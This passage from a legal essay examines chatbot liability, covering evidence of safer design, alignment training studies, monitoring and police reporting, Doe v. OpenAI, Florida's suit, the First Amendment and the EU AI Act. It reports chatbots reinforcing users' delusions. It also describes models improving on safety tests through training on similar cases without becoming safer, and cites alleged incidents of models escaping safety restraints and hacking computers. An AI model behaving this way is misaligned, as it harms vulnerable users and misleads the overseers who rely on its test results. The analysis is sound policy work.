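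The neighbor could use such a document to show that the developer controls the general character of its model's replies and had recognized the danger of agreeing with delusions. It would be weaker proof that the developer could have prevented the reply, because a company can write down a goal that nobody yet knows how to reach, and Anthropic's constitution says that training is imperfect. Courts usually treat a company's internal rules as evidence of reasonable care rather than as the legal standard, since otherwise the company with the strictest rules would face the greatest liability.

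Test results are better evidence of feasibility. For example, OpenAI's tests showed a large improvement in how an updated GPT-5 handled difficult conversations about psychosis and mania. If the developer already had a similar result while the neighbor's attacker was using the older model, that would suggest that a safer design existed and that the company had chosen not to release it. An improvement made after the attack would be less useful. In federal court, a plaintiff cannot use later repairs to prove a defect, but may use them to show feasibility if the defendant disputes it. California's version of this rule does not protect defendants in strict liability cases.

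Florida's attorney general is already using OpenAI's statements this way. The state's complaint against the company opens with a screenshot of its parental control policy, according to the Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026). In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office also accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings.

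This might persuade companies to test less and to publish vaguer rules. Liability could also have the opposite effect. Henderson and colleagues ask whether the problems that testers find create a legal risk that gives companies a reason to invest in safety. A recklessness standard, such as the one in the GUARD Act, gives companies the most reason to avoid testing, because it covers only risks they knew about. Negligence gives them less reason, because failing to test for an obvious danger can be careless. Under strict liability, a company may have to pay whether or not it knew of a defect, so it has good reason to find defects before they cause harm.

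Even under strict liability, developers have some incentive to stay ignorant of their products' dangers. An unreleased safer version would be strong evidence for a plaintiff, and a record showing that executives knew of the danger can lead to punitive damages. A legislature could reduce this incentive by requiring particular tests or by keeping a company's good-faith test results out of evidence. Excluding the results would protect honest testers but also deprive some injured people of their best proof.

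### Whether safer training would have worked

A plaintiff who proposes better training has to show that it would have changed the chatbot's reply in the sixth week, not just its answers to the developer's test questions. Both the plaintiff and the developer can find support in research on alignment training.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models at Anthropic. The researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then tested it in fictional scenarios where the model itself faced the dilemma. Its misbehavior on the test fell almost to zero. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about the constitution. Training a model directly on cases that resembled the test improved its test results, but separate audits found no matching improvement.

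The neighbor's expert would cite the first result as evidence that a feasible method can change behavior in situations quite unlike the training examples. The developer's expert would answer that the fictional dilemmas concerned what an AI system should do and did not involve agreeing with a frightened man for six weeks. That objection is strong because developers say their safeguards weaken in long conversations. The developer could also quote Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), written for the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

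The result about direct training also matters for negligence, because a developer can raise a model's score on a test for delusions by training it on similar conversations, without making it safer elsewhere. A high score is therefore weak evidence of reasonable care unless somebody also tested the model in conversations that did not resemble its training. A developer that wants to rely on its tests should keep some of them from the people who train the model.

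Because training is unreliable, the neighbor would probably do better to propose a safeguard outside the model. A limit on the length of a chat, or a rule that sends flagged conversations to a reviewer, does not depend on whether training worked. Monitors also have limits. Lindsey reported that Anthropic's product monitoring already included tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but that they were not yet reliable enough to be the main defense. A plaintiff who overstates what such tools can do might persuade a jury, but developers would then pay damages for not doing something that nobody can do.

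### Refusals, surveillance and reports to the police

Free speech groups most often warn that chatbots will refuse to discuss whole subjects. Tone cites a tracker that lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. He argues that developers can't review every reply, so they would have to use imprecise tools, and people would lose practical help with things like leaky roofs and cleaning chemicals.

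In the neighbor's case, a careful developer would not need to make its chatbot refuse the subject. Some people do have neighbors who poison dogs, and treating every such complaint as a symptom would insult them and might leave them in danger. The chatbot could say that it cannot know what happened, suggest a veterinarian or a camera, and tell the man plainly not to confront anyone. This would burden other users very little. Refusal is a more serious concern for fiction, history and frank talk about suicide, where a nervous developer may find it cheaper to have the chatbot end the conversation than to train it to respond well.

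Monitoring could also invade the privacy of many users who pose no threat. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose that one in every 100,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users is planning violence, and that a detector catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. The detector would find 8,100 people who were planning violence and flag about 900,000 who were not, so more than 99 percent of the flags would be wrong. Reviewers could read hundreds of thousands of private conversations a week, many of them about marriages and illnesses. Lior warns that a broad duty might encourage companies to watch their users and give governments access to what they collect.

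Human readers also make mistakes, as the Doe case shows. One conversation the plaintiff cited as alarming was titled "Fetal suffocation calculation." In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), Volokh guesses from the exhibits that the title referred to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women harms the fetus. If so, the title reflected his delusion about curing sleep apnea, not a plan to suffocate anyone.

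Such errors are more dangerous when developers report users to the police, since a visit from armed officers can endanger someone who already thinks he is under attack. Not reporting can also have terrible results. OpenAI suspended the account of a British Columbia user in June 2025 but did not tell the police, because it had no evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. On February 10, 2026, the user killed eight people and herself in Tumbler Ridge. Lior calls the case relatively straightforward, because software had flagged the content and people had reviewed it. It is a good argument for requiring developers to take some action, but a call to the police in June might not have prevented a shooting eight months later.

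OpenAI's threshold also brings back a kind of imminence requirement. That is reasonable for deciding when to call the police, because the company is predicting harm and may be wrong about the person. A developer can justify milder steps on much weaker evidence. After the flag in the fifth week, it could have made the chatbot stop agreeing that the neighbor was an intruder, without a report or a human reader. It might then suspend the account if the user began to describe an attack, and it would call the police when he had a named target and a real plan.

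Lior also notes that a duty triggered by knowledge may discourage companies from monitoring at all, although she expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance. A duty to run an automatic detector that changes the chatbot's behavior would partly avoid this problem, because the company's obligation would depend less on whether an employee had read a chat.

### The order in Doe v. OpenAI

The Doe case is also the clearest example of a court stepping in before the harm is over. Doe alleges that GPT-4o persuaded her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur, that powerful people were after him because he had found a cure for sleep apnea. He allegedly used GPT-4o to write dozens of psychological reports that portrayed Doe as dangerous, and sent them to her family, friends and clients. In August 2025, OpenAI's software flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated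 his account. According to the complaint, an employee reviewed the account the next day, decided the deactivation was a mistake and restored access. Doe says that when she reported the man in November, OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and then did nothing.

Police arrested the man in January 2026. A criminal court found him incompetent to stand trial and committed him, then ordered his release because the state took too long to transfer him to a mental health facility. OpenAI says it suspended his account on April 8, when it first learned of the situation. Doe sued the next day. On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked until a hearing on May 6 and to give Doe's lawyers the man's chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

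Since OpenAI had already suspended the account, the order mainly stopped it from reinstating the user, which it had allegedly done before. The order therefore burdened the user more than the company. OpenAI cited *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. The Volokh Conspiracy points out that the user was not a party to Doe's suit, so a court cut off his access to a means of communication without hearing from him. Volokh accepts that such an order may sometimes be justified, especially after a finding that a person is seriously ill and has committed a crime. A court could address much of the objection by notifying the user and giving him a lawyer.

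The permanent injunction Doe wants is a much larger step. It would require OpenAI to prevent ChatGPT from reinforcing delusions, preserve and act on its own safety flags, and submit to regular audits. The requirement to act on flags would have helped the neighbor and is fairly easy to enforce, because a court can check whether anyone reviewed a flag. To enforce the requirement on delusions, a judge would have to supervise what ChatGPT tells millions of people.

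Doe would have more trouble recovering damages than the neighbor would. The Volokh Conspiracy describes her injuries as apparently pure emotional distress, which negligence and product liability law rarely compensate without a physical injury. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that courts extend the duty of care to emotional and economic harm when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. Volokh suggests a more conventional route through defamation law, since the reports may have defamed Doe and a plaintiff can recover for emotional distress from negligent defamation without a physical injury.

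### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida wants a court to control much more than one account. In June 2026, its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on ten counts: four of deceptive and unfair trade practices, two of negligence, two of product liability, one of fraudulent misrepresentation and one of public nuisance (Quartz, 2026). According to the Miami Herald, the state argues that ChatGPT keeps users talking by agreeing with them and reinforcing their delusions, because longer conversations produce more data and subscriptions. A federal judge returned the case to the Florida courts in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

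The deception counts have an advantage over any claim the neighbor could plead, because the court would not have to decide whether a chatbot's replies are speech. If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe when it knew otherwise, people at the company wrote those words to sell a product, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. But these counts would hold the company liable only for what it said about the chatbot, and the simplest way for it to avoid liability would be to say less.

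*Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction on September 28. The motion cites incidents in which OpenAI's models escaped safety restraints and broke into other organizations' computers, and the alleged collection of data from children under thirteen. OpenAI answered that it wanted to work with Florida and other states on rules for the whole industry. No court appears to have ruled on the request by early December. Hacking by an AI agent may be a good reason for a court to intervene, but it has little to do with whether a chatbot talks people into violence. An order that stopped development altogether would also block a great deal of lawful speech to prevent a small amount of harm, which is hard to reconcile with any form of heightened scrutiny.

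### Which duties would survive the First Amendment

Legislatures have more freedom when a rule does not depend on what a chatbot says. Daniel Lyons, writing for AEI, expects courts to apply strict scrutiny to rules about content, such as bans on messages that promote self-harm or anorexia, and to strike most of them down. He expects intermediate scrutiny for rules about privacy, disclosure and content-neutral age checks. That test requires a substantial government interest and a reasonably close fit between the rule and that interest.

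SB 243's duty to disclose that a chatbot is AI should survive a First Amendment challenge because it requires only a short factual statement that few people would dispute. The required reminder to take a break is a little more vulnerable because it contains advice, but it is brief and leaves the user free to continue.

It is harder to predict whether courts would uphold the crisis protocol. It depends on what the user and the chatbot are discussing, so a challenger could call it content-based. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made pregnancy centers opposed to abortion tell clients about state services that included it. A crisis hotline is much less controversial, so a duty to refer suicidal users to one has a good chance of being upheld. A duty to suppress all content about suicide would probably fail if a court read it to cover novels and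 debates about assisted dying.

Supporters of age checks for chatbots rely on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold Texas's age verification law for pornographic websites. Justice Thomas applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that the state may keep minors from material obscene for them and that adults have no right to avoid proving their age. The decision supports age checks for sexual chatbots. It gives much less support to the GUARD Act's ban on companions for minors, because most companion conversations are not obscene even for minors, and the Court protected minors' access to violent video games in *Brown*.

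A law that required developers to keep chatbots from ever affirming a dangerous belief would conflict with *Chiles v. Salazar*, the ruling on Colorado's conversion therapy ban. Like that ban, it would discriminate by viewpoint, since a chatbot could tell the man that his neighbor is innocent but not that the neighbor is guilty. The state could answer that whether somebody is poisoning a dog is a matter of fact, and that the man has shown signs of violence. These points would help in this case, but a legislature would have to define "dangerous belief" without including religious or political convictions that officials find alarming. A legally safer rule would require that a chatbot not urge violence against an identifiable person, whatever the reason.

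Another test is xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification," the use of AI to make fake nude pictures of real people. xAI makes the chatbot Grok. Such a law is easier to define than a ban on harmful persuasion, because anyone can see whether a picture shows a real person undressed, and making one without that person's consent is harmful whether or not it changes a viewer's mind. A victory for the state would therefore not establish that it can regulate how a chatbot argues. But a court that rejected such a specific rule would be unlikely to accept a vaguer one, so a ruling for xAI would matter more for persuasion.

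### The European rule

EU law has no equivalent of the Brandenburg test. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques to distort people's behavior. The distortion must impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or someone else. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

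The harm need not be imminent or criminal, so a regulator could consider all six weeks of the man's conversation together, and a suicide would count just as an assault would. The system only has to cause the distortion, even if nobody aimed for it. According to the Act's introductory notes, the company need not have intended the harm either. To comply, a developer would have to look for manipulation in training and testing, including the kind that Williams, Carroll and colleagues found when they rewarded models for user approval.

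The neighbor's case would still be contestable. A regulator would have to show that the chatbot had impaired the man's judgment, though his illness may already have done so, and that he would not otherwise have attacked. It would also have to treat constant agreement as a "purposefully manipulative" technique. A developer that trained its model on approval ratings could say that it did not intend to manipulate anyone, and the regulator would reply that "purposefully" describes what the technique does, not what the company intended.
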